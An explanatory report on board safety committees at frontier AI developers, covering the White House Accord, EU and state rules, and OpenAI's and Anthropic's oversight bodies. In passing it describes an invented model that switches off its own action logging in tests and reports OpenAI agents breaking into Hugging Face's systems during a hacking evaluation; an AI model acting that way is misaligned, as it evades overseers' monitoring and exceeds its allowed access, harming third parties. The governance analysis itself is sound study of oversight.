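# Board safety committees at frontier AI developers: rules on independence, membership, disclosure and repair

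## What is a board safety committee, and what would rules for one cover?

A board safety committee is a group of company directors who oversee the safety and security of the company's AI models. Boards have long had committees for accounts, execut pay and choosing new directors, but AI safety committees are much newer. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised to have one when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. The accord calls for an independent board committee that receives reports from internal teams and outside auditors and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

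No agreed rule defines a board safety committee. The pledge does not specify what makes a director independent, how many directors the committee needs, or what follows if one of them leaves. The National Law Review points out that it also leaves open the committee's working methods and its duties once an auditor has reported something serious. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company could claim to have kept that promise with a committee of three outsiders who have never done business with it, or with a single director who is an old friend of the chief executive.

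### Boards, committees and managers

Many large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's law is a good guide to what a board is. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The board may have as few as one member, and every member must be a human being. Shareholders can normally elect and remove directors.

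The directors of a large company meet several times a year and leave its daily running to managers, whom Delaware law calls officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance. The board chooses the officers unless the company's bylaws (its internal rules) set another method. The chief executive often sits on the board too, so a director is not necessarily independent of management.

Anthropic's structure shows why the difference between directors and managers matters. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. To remove him, the trustees would have to work through the directors they elect.

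A full board cannot go through everything together, so it hands parts of its work to committees. In Delaware a committee may consist of one director, while the California Corporations Code requires at least two, who serve at the pleasure of the board. A Delaware board can give a committee nearly all of its own powers. The main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving matters that by law require a shareholder vote, such as most mergers. A board could therefore lawfully give its safety committee the power to stop the release of a model, or no power beyond reading reports. One has to read the bylaws or the resolution that created the committee to learn which powers it has, because its title does not show them.

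### Other bodies that watch over safety

An internal safety team is made up of employees who test models, look for dangerous behaviour and build safeguards. They usually answer to managers, some of whom also want the model released on time. The Accord calls for an internal team that checks whether the company's controls work and sends its reports to the board committee, among other recipients.

An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that a company allows to examine its models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi describes some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.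 On terms like these, an evaluator can find a problem and make it public, but it has no authority to hold back a release.

An advisory council is a panel of outside experts that the company consults. Its members have no vote on the board and owe the company none of the legal duties that directors owe. Managers may follow or ignore the council's advice.

The point of a board safety committee is that its members are directors, who share the legal power to run the company and can give managers orders if the board has authorized them to. But they do this part-time, and few of them will read raw test results. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. In practice, the committee relies on what the safety team and the evaluators bring it, so it would not know much if the safety team were weak.

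### Kinds of company

Which rules bind a committee depends partly on what kind of company it belongs to.

A listed company is one whose shares trade on a stock exchange. It must follow the exchange's rules, including some on board committees, or the exchange can remove its shares from trading. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and SpaceX, which now appears among the Accord's signatories where xAI did in September, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

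Founders, employees and investment funds typically hold a private company's shares. The shares are not traded on a stock exchange, so exchange rules do not apply. State company law, the company's charter and its contracts with investors govern the company's board committees.

A controlled company is a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Stock exchanges exempt such companies from some committee rules. Anthropic is one because the trust elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates new directors. Without the exemption, that committee would have to be independent.

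A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. This status does not depend on where the shares trade, so Anthropic can be a public benefit corporation, a listed company and a controlled company at once. It does not require a company to have a safety committee.

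### Why people start from the audit committee

The audit committee is a well-known example of an independent board committee that US law already requires. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in response to the collapse of the energy trader Enron at the end of 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom in the middle of 2002. Both had published accounts that badly misstated their finances, and both had been audited by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The Act requires US exchanges, with some exemptions, to refuse to list a company unless it has an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, roughly those who take no other fees from the company and have no affiliation with it. The committee, rather than management, hires the outside auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.

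Oversight of AI safety resembles oversight of a company's accounts. Managers produce the accounts, internal auditors test the controls behind them, an outside firm tests them again, and a committee of directors hears from both. The National Law Review says the Accord follows the same sequence, which it calls familiar in risk management. People drafting rules for a safety committee can therefore borrow definitions that have been in use for two decades.

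The comparison with audit committees is imperfect, though. Financial auditors belong to a licensed profession and measure a company's figures against published accounting standards. The Accord has no testing methods and no qualifications for auditors. An audit committee can ask whether the accounts follow the standards, but a safety committee will often have to decide for itself how safe is safe enough. That is a harder job, and independence alone is poor preparation for it. The audit committee requirement also applies through the stock exchanges, so it does not cover private companies.

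### Four kinds of rule

Rules for a safety committee fall into four kinds. *Composition* rules cover how many members it has, what they must know and who appoints them. *Independence* rules list the ties to the company or its managers that disqualify a director. *Disclosure* rules set out what the company must tell outsiders about the committee, and when. *Cure* rules set how long the company has to repair a committee that breaks the other rules, and what happens if the company fails to do so.

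An invented case shows how they differ. Holm AI, a private Delaware company, has seven directors. Three of them form its safety committee: a retired cyber-defence official, a computer scientist and a former hospital executive. Holm plans to release a new model on 1 March 2027. On 12 February the computer scientist resigns from the board and gives no public reason. In the same week an outside evaluator reports that in a few test runs the model switched off the software logging its actions.

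If Holm has no rules of its own, Delaware's defaults apply, and they hardly slow it down. A committee can act when a majority of the directors *then serving* on it are present, and a majority of those present decides. With two members left, both must attend and both must agree, since a majority of two is two. If one more resigned, the last member would make up a lawful committee and could clear the release alone. The board could also put any other director into the empty seat, the chief executive included. (The Delaware Code lets a board name alternates in advance too, but they stand in for an "absent or disqualified" member, which does not obviously cover a seat that nobody holds.)

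Now suppose that Holm has to follow a composition rule with a minimum of three members. The committee is in breach from the day the computer scientist leaves. The consequences depend largely on whether a committee in breach can still make valid decisions, a detail that drafters can easily overlook. If it can't, either the release waits or the full board decides, including its managers. If it can, the minimum has little force until some deadline passes. A requirement for technical expertise would narrow the choice of successor further, since only the departing member had it. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members at the time of its prospectus, KSL reports, so a minimum of three would have put it in breach immediately.

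The board proposes to fill the seat with a director who is a partner in an investment fund. She has never worked for Holm, but her fund owns 8% of it and stands to gain if the model comes out on time. A bright-line test disqualifies a director automatically when a stated fact or sum is present, so if the limit were a 5% holding, she could not serve. Under a test that relies on the board's judgement, her fellow directors could find her independent despite the holding. Delaware law relies on the board's judgement in a related setting. Directors and a controlling shareholder can gain protection from certain lawsuits over a deal between that shareholder and the company if, among other conditions, the deal is approved by a committee of at least two members, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested. But that determination concerns a director's stake in one transaction, while a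 safety committee's members will face the same commercial pressure at every release.

Without a disclosure rule, Holm's customers might not hear about any of this. A rule could require the company to publish the members' names and to report a vacancy within a set number of days. Customers notified within a week would know before the release, but if the vacancy were disclosed only in an annual report, they might not find out until the following winter. The rule's drafters would also have to decide whether Holm must publish the computer scientist's reasons for leaving, if she gave the board any. Outsiders would view a resignation over the logging problem very differently from one over a new job.

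A cure rule might give Holm sixty days from 12 February to find a new member. That period would end on 13 April, six weeks after the release, so Holm could release the model with a short-handed committee and still meet the deadline. This is less of a problem for audit committees because company accounts come out on a fixed calendar, whereas a developer sets its own release dates and can move them. A cure rule for AI developers therefore probably has to cover what the company may do in the meantime as well as how long it has. It also has to fit the independence rule, because a stricter test leaves fewer candidates and makes an honest search take longer.

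### Repairing the committee and repairing the model

"Remediation" can mean repairing a defective committee, as seating a new director would do for Holm's, or fixing a safety problem, such as a model that switches off its own logging. In the Accord, it means fixing safety problems. The committee is to ensure that the company fixes what its teams and auditors find, but the Accord contains no procedure for repairing the committee itself.

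The board or the shareholders repair a composition fault by filling a seat, while engineers repair a safety problem by finding out why the model behaved as it did, changing it or its safeguards, and testing it again. Anyone with a list of members and a copy of the rules can usually see when a composition fault began and ended, at least where the independence test is clear-cut. Whether a safety problem is gone is a technical judgement on which the safety team and the evaluator may disagree. A fixed number of days therefore suits a vacancy reasonably well but a safety problem much less well, because a deadline may encourage a quick patch that removes the behaviour from the tests but not from the model.

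Holm has both problems at once. The two remaining members must decide before 1 March whether the engineers have fixed the logging problem, and the colleague who could have checked the evaluator's methods has just left.

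## What do laws, pledges and bills now ask of AI developers' boards?

Holm AI, the invented developer with an empty seat on its safety committee and a release due on 1 March, would get little help from the measures governments and companies have agreed so far. The White House Accord calls for an independent board committee but gives no way to tell whether a company has one. The European Union's code of practice accepts a board committee as one way to organise oversight. California's law on frontier developers leaves the structure of the board to the company but requires it to pass staff warnings about safety to its directors.

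### The wording of the Accord

The one-page Accord, as reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". In the bottom layer, internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.

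The top layer, an "independent committee of the board of directors", is the only part that concerns boards. The committee is to "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors, and "to ensure any issues identified are remediated".

Earlier pledges contained even less about boards. The voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023 covered matters such as security testing and labelling AI-generated content, but not boards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks", which a company could do without involving any of its directors.

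Several of the Accord's words could bear more than one meaning, and the differences are large enough to matter in practice.

The Accord uses "independent" to describe the committee, not each of its members, whereas every member of an audit committee must be independent. A signatory could therefore argue that a committee of two outsiders and the chief executive is independent because the outsiders can outvote him. That argument would be weak, but the Accord's text does not rule it out.

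The Accord uses the verb "designate" for setting up the committee, according to the National Law Review. Delaware's company statute uses the same verb for creating a committee, so lawyers would find the wording normal. But a board can also designate an existing committee. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are all publicly listed and have audit committees. A board could arguably satisfy the Accord by passing one resolution that adds AI safety to its audit committee's duties, which would give the job to people chosen for their knowledge of accounts.

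Readers have already disagreed about what the committee is supposed to "oversee". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), takes it to be the internal and external auditors. In Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* it is the controls, and in the National Law Review it is the auditors' reports. A committee that oversees auditors might expect to choose them, set their fees and order further tests, while one that oversees reports might only read them. The pledge's grammar favours Crowell & Moring's reading, because "oversee" and "receive reports from" share an object, but the grammar of a one-page pledge is a weak basis for deciding the committee's powers.

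"Ensure" is the strongest word in the clause, but a committee can hardly ensure that engineers repair a model unless it can give them orders or hold back the release. The Accord gives it neither power, so each board would have to grant those powers itself. If Holm had signed, its two remaining committee members would know that they must see the logging problem fixed, but not whether the model must be held back until then.

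### The dates agreed in December

At a meeting on 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force and representatives of the six signatories agreed dates for carrying out parts of the Accord. According to a White House statement quoted by CNA, by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the same date.

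In the audit committee model, the committee hires the auditor. Here, the auditor is due a month before the committee has to hold its first meeting. A board could form its committee early and let it choose the auditor. Otherwise, managers will probably choose the auditor and the committee will inherit it.

The December statement also narrows the committee's first task from making sure that the company repairs safety problems, as in the Accord, to meeting and reviewing "its compliance with the Accord". A committee could do this by meeting once in late January and confirming that the company has a safety team and a signed contract with an auditor, without discussing any model.

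IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws partly on the US outlet Semafor, describes a firmer promise, in which the companies undertake to establish their committees by 31 January. The White House's own words, as quoted by CNA, are better evidence, and they commit the companies only to aim for a meeting.

The standards the committee would use to measure compliance are also unsettled. The Accord lists particular dangers, whereas the December statement refers to controls on "critical areas", which IT之家 points out nobody has yet fully defined. The companies' own minimum standards are due on the same day as the committee's meeting, so a committee that meets early in January may have no finished standards to apply.

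When Trump announced the task force on 4 October, as the Super Intelligence Force, he gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. Its report is therefore due by 1 February 2027, the day after the committees are supposed to have met. The task force could report whether six meetings took place, but it could hardly judge their quality.

### What the signatories and the critics make of it

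In the Accord, the signatories describe the controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and expect them to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, Hindustan Times reports, while Trump described it as "almost like a constitution". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the board committee is meant to stop safety from remaining a technical matter inside the engineering organisation.

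The National Law Review adds that developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and that a detailed rule about how to build a model could soon be out of date. A rule about who has to check the model and who has to hear the results should last longer. The companies could well have made this argument themselves, and it seems right for board committees in particular. A requirement for three independent members would mean the same thing after the next generation of models as it does today.

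Most of the criticism concerns enforcement. Even before the White House released the text, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that the Accord raised questions about enforcement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by the news site Axios, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The National Law Review, in more measured terms, also notes that the Accord has no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance.

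The same article questions only the auditors' independence. The company picks and pays them, no one has set qualifications for them, and the company may keep their reports private. Each of these points also applies to board committees. A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, the company pays them, and the Accord does not require the committee to publish anything. Critics have so far focused much less on the committees than on the auditors.

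The Oversight Board published its open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), two days after the signing. Meta set up the Board to review the company's decisions on what users may post, so the Board has some experience of overseeing the company that created it.

One signatory has since moved much closer to the critics' position. In an essay published on 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that voluntary measures by individual companies are insufficient and that only law can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). His view is compatible with the Accord, which allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but the Accord sets no timetable for legislation and Amodei wants it soon.

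The Accord also covers few companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The text is addressed to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Crowell & Moring observe that many more companies deploy these models than train them, and that it is unclear whether the deployers will adopt the Accord.

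The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and those meetings would be an obvious place to agree on a definition of independence. Crowell & Moring warn that the arrangement may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement about who may sit on a committee should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because it restricts competition far less. The companies' lawyers may still prefer that each company write its own definition, which could result in six different definitions.

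### The European Union's code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific than the Accord about where oversight belongs but requires less independence. Its Safety and Security chapter is meant for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

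Companies agree in the chapter's eighth commitment to divide responsibility for these risks. Somebody must oversee the whole process, particular executives must be responsible for the risks their part of the business creates, another executive must support and monitor that work, and an auditor or someone in a similar role must provide assurance that the process functions.

Under the Code, a company's oversight arrangement is presumed to be good enough if it assigns the task to a specific committee of "the management body in its supervisory function", such as its risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body, such as a council. Smaller companies may give the job mainly to one board member. A developer that does none of this is not automatically in breach, but it has to show that its own arrangement serves the same purpose.

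The Code has no independence test for the committee's members. "Supervisory function" suggests people who oversee management rather than belong to it, and some countries, such as Germany, enforce that separation by law. Large companies there have two boards, and nobody may sit on both. In a Delaware company, executives and outsiders sit together on a single board, so the phrase rules out fewer people.

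Oddly, the Code is stricter about an executive than about committee members. The senior manager who monitors systemic risk, such as a chief risk officer, must not also be in charge of the research or product development that creates that risk. This is close to a bright-line test, because one can usually check it against an organisation chart. The Code could easily have included a similar rule for committee members.

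Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must show this another way. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. A poor oversight arrangement could therefore, in principle, lead to a fine. A vacancy like Holm's probably would not, because the committee would still exist and still have the task.

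Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Nvidia was not on the Commission's list of signatories that August. In the Accord, Meta made a commitment on board oversight that it had declined to make in Europe a year earlier.

### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

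SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure that it follows its own procedures. The company may describe a board committee or a group of managers. The law does not require a board committee or define an independent director.

It does require some safety reports to reach the directors. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. If a Holm engineer had used this channel to report that the model was switching off its own logs, all the directors would have had to hear of it within about three months. The directors could then decide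 what to do, but with the release two weeks away, the model could have been out before they heard.

SB 53 can also turn a company's own promises into duties, which may prove the more useful provision. A large developer that fails to comply with its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Suppose that Holm is big enough for these rules, and that its framework contains the sentence "a committee of at least three directors, none of them employed by the company, approves every release". A release approved by only two directors would then violate the framework, and therefore the law, even if legislators had never decided how many members a committee needs.

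This has two weaknesses. First, Holm can change the framework, and the law gives it thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. If it deleted the sentence on 20 February, it could release the model on 1 March and publish the justification on 22 March. Second, a company cannot break a promise if it promises nothing precise, so a cautious lawyer would advise Holm to write "appropriate board oversight" and leave out the number three.

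New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to "designate senior personnel" to be responsible for compliance, meaning managers, and did not require a board committee. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, which does not require a board committee either.

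Crowell & Moring identify Illinois as the one state that requires safety audits; others require published plans and reports of serious incidents. The firm mentions no duty on the board in any of these laws. In October 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating auditors. The states have legislated more on who may audit a developer than on who inside the company must receive the findings. For a financial audit, that would be a committee of independent directors.

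### Congress and the federal agencies

The main federal bill in this area is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Crowell & Moring say it shares many principles with the Accord and the state laws, including "robust internal risk management, strong corporate governance, and independent third-party evaluation". Corporate governance usually involves boards, so the phrase might refer to a duty on directors, but it might also mean something like California's "internal governance practices", which a company can satisfy without its board. Crowell & Moring's summary does not mention directors or a committee.

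The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a very different House and Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

It is not clear who would handle a new bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against one to protect their committees' authority. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. If so, the next rule about an AI developer's board may well come from a state.

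Amodei's essay suggests what at least one developer will tell Congress. He wants the law to require risk assessments, embed outside evaluators within AI companies and let the government halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He would also bar developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. The priorities The Business Times lists do not include a duty on boards, and the three bills Amodei endorses by name concern exports of chips and other technology. A board committee could still matter even if the government had the power to stop a model, because the government would not be in the building every day and somebody inside the company would have to act on what the embedded evaluators found.

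The National Law Review describes a law Congress could pass that would require developers to maintain certain controls, have outsiders assess them, and give the assessments to an independent board committee. Regulators would then set minimum standards for auditor independence, testing methods, reporting, confidentiality and the repair of safety problems, but not for the committee's independence. A statute drafted this way would copy the main gap in the Accord into law, and companies would have to guess what "independent" means and could be punished for guessing wrong.

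Federal agencies can press boards without a new statute. On the day of the December meeting, the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises limits on what automated systems may do by themselves, continuous monitoring, and independent testing. Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance efforts when deciding how to deal with misconduct. A working safety committee might therefore count in a developer's favour after something has gone wrong, but that would not oblige the developer to have one.

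The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, has received a more relevant proposal. In 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that it require companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. Such a rule would require companies to describe their oversight but would not set a minimum standard for it.

The table compares these measures. Its entries for Illinois and the FRONTIER Act are based on Crowell & Moring's brief summary, so the legal texts may contain rules that those entries mark "not mentioned".

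| Instrument | Legal force | Board committee required | Independence defined | Minimum size | Cure period for the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, with the December 2026 dates | Voluntary | Yes; companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 | No | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary to sign; helps to show compliance with the binding AI Act | No; a committee is one accepted arrangement | No | None; smaller companies may rely mainly on one board member | None |
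| California, SB 53 | Binding; up to $1 million per violation | No; directors receive staff safety reports each quarter | No | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | No | No | None | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State law | Not mentioned by Crowell & Moring | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed | Not mentioned; "strong corporate governance" only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

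## Which AI developers have such a committee, and who sits on it?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board safety committee. OpenAI's is older. It is also much better documented, because two state attorneys general wrote its main powers into their terms for allowing the company to restructure in October 2025. Nvidia created a similar-sounding committee in November 2026, but it deals with national security and exports. When Google and Meta entered the White House Accord, they had committees with duties much wider than AI. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so SpaceX's board would have to provide the committee.

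### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after the company started training its next frontier model. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also chaired the committee and led it with three other directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's own chief executive. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff, most of them AI researchers, were also members. The committee had ninety days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to advise his own board on the safety of the company he ran, and he would have had to carry out whatever the board decided.

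Two more directors joined that summer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August and became the first AI researcher among the committee's directors. He works mostly on AI safety and the robustness of models, according to OpenAI (2024).

In September the board reorganized the committee. Altman, Taylor and the staff members left, Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Until then the committee could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that it could now supervise the safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

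OpenAI presented the new committee as independent, though all four members also sat on the board they advised. Only directors can exercise a board's powers, so a committee of outsiders would have had no more authority than an advisory council. But there was still some reason to doubt the committee's independence, because Altman kept his own board seat and the four members went on making the company's other big decisions with the man whose launches they were supposed to review.

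At least one member of OpenAI's committee, D'Angelo, has overruled Altman before. He is the only remaining director from the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him soon afterwards, according to Inside Philanthropy. The episode is mixed evidence about what directors can do at OpenAI. The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but Altman still holds the job and most of the directors from that time have left.

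### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later developed a business under the nonprofit's oversight. In 2024 the company planned to end that oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and reviewed the plan. OpenAI then revised the plan so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which would run the business. Neither attorney general objected to the revised plan, but each obtained commitments first.

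The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's terms. The California Attorney General (2025) set out California's terms in a memorandum that OpenAI signed on 27 October. The two documents match on most points about the safety committee.

Under both, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and may not move to the company's. This keeps it at a distance from the shareholders, but a committee of one corporation does not normally have authority over another. To address this, the terms let the Foundation appoint and remove all the company's directors. They also require the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security, with a copy to California's attorney general. The contract is probably more useful, because it lets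 the committee delay a product by withholding approval, without the Foundation taking the drastic step of dismissing the company's whole board.

The committee oversees safety and security practices across the OpenAI group during both model development and deployment. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The terms do not name any circumstances in which it must halt one.

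The terms also require the directors of OpenAI Group, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. California's memorandum applies the same rule to members of the safety committee. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose.

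Every member of the safety committee except its chair could lawfully sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. The chair must be a Foundation director and must stay off the company's board, but he can observe all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be off the company's board, but that director did not have to be a member of the safety committee.

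California requires directors who sit on two boards to take annual training on their duties to each board. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer teach the course. The compliance officer is an odd choice, because the course covers when directors should disregard the company's interests.

A larger gap in the memorandum is that it does not require the safety committee to consist solely of independent directors, or set a minimum size for it. It does require this independence of the company's audit and risk, compensation, and nominating committees, and it describes independent directors as people who are not employees or managers and who, in the judgement of the company's board, have no relationship that could compromise them. On a strict reading, the Foundation's board could put Altman back on the safety committee. OpenAI would have to tell California in advance about a material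 change to the committee's authority, but that does not obviously include a change of members. Delaware's right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover one.

Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (Fortune, 2025). The California memorandum supports his account. It traces the committee's authority to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The main change was that OpenAI could no longer quietly withdraw those powers.

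Critics doubted that anyone would use them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever made the business follow its values. He has a point, but a committee that objects early and gets its way in private would leave no public evidence either, so outsiders can't easily tell it from one that never objects.

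### OpenAI's committee in 2026

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. He will now take no part in its model evaluations or in any of its work involving OpenAI.

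In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk that rapid progress in AI leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He does not mean his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he says the rest of the world should judge developers by results it can verify from outside.

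Christiano attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter give the Foundation two directors who are not also directors of the company, the number Delaware required by late October 2026. It is less clear whether he also meets California's requirement. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director", NFP being the nonprofit, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed it. He counts if "current" means serving when the year runs out, which fits the purpose of the clause better. If it means serving at the date of signing, which is closer to the wording, he does not count, and one of the directors of October 2025 had to give up a seat on the company's board.

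The committee probably has five members now: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. D'Angelo was still serving in August 2026. Nakasone and Seligman have been members since 2024, and both were on the Foundation's board in June 2026, when OpenAI listed all its directors except Altman as independent. None of the five is an OpenAI manager. But if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still have seats on the company's board, company directors are a majority of the committee that checks the company.

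The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the restructuring a major loss for the public but accepts that the nonprofit at least kept responsibility for safety. It writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right, and that the arrangement's most significant test came nine months after the restructuring. That was July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

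The break-in shows that a power over releases can come too late. According to METR's August 2026 report, the agents were being evaluated for hacking ability, so they did their damage before there was a release to halt. The committee's authority over model development should cover such evaluations, but the attorneys general spelled out only the power to stop a release. To stop a test or a training run, the committee would have to rely on the more general wording about mitigation and approval.

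A dispute that autumn concerned how the committee learns of problems. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety and alignment staff, and a week later they wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they had worked within the norms of the time, and that their abrupt dismissal left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. This is only their account. But if staff are as afraid as they say, the committee's formal powers can't solve the problem, because its five part-time directors are unlikely to find a flaw in a model if no employee dares to mention it.

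### Anthropic's trust and Anthropic's committee

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influence the company by electing and removing four of its seven directors. The trust is not a committee of the board, though people often mention it alongside OpenAI's committee. Its trustees are not directors and have no vote on whether to release a model.

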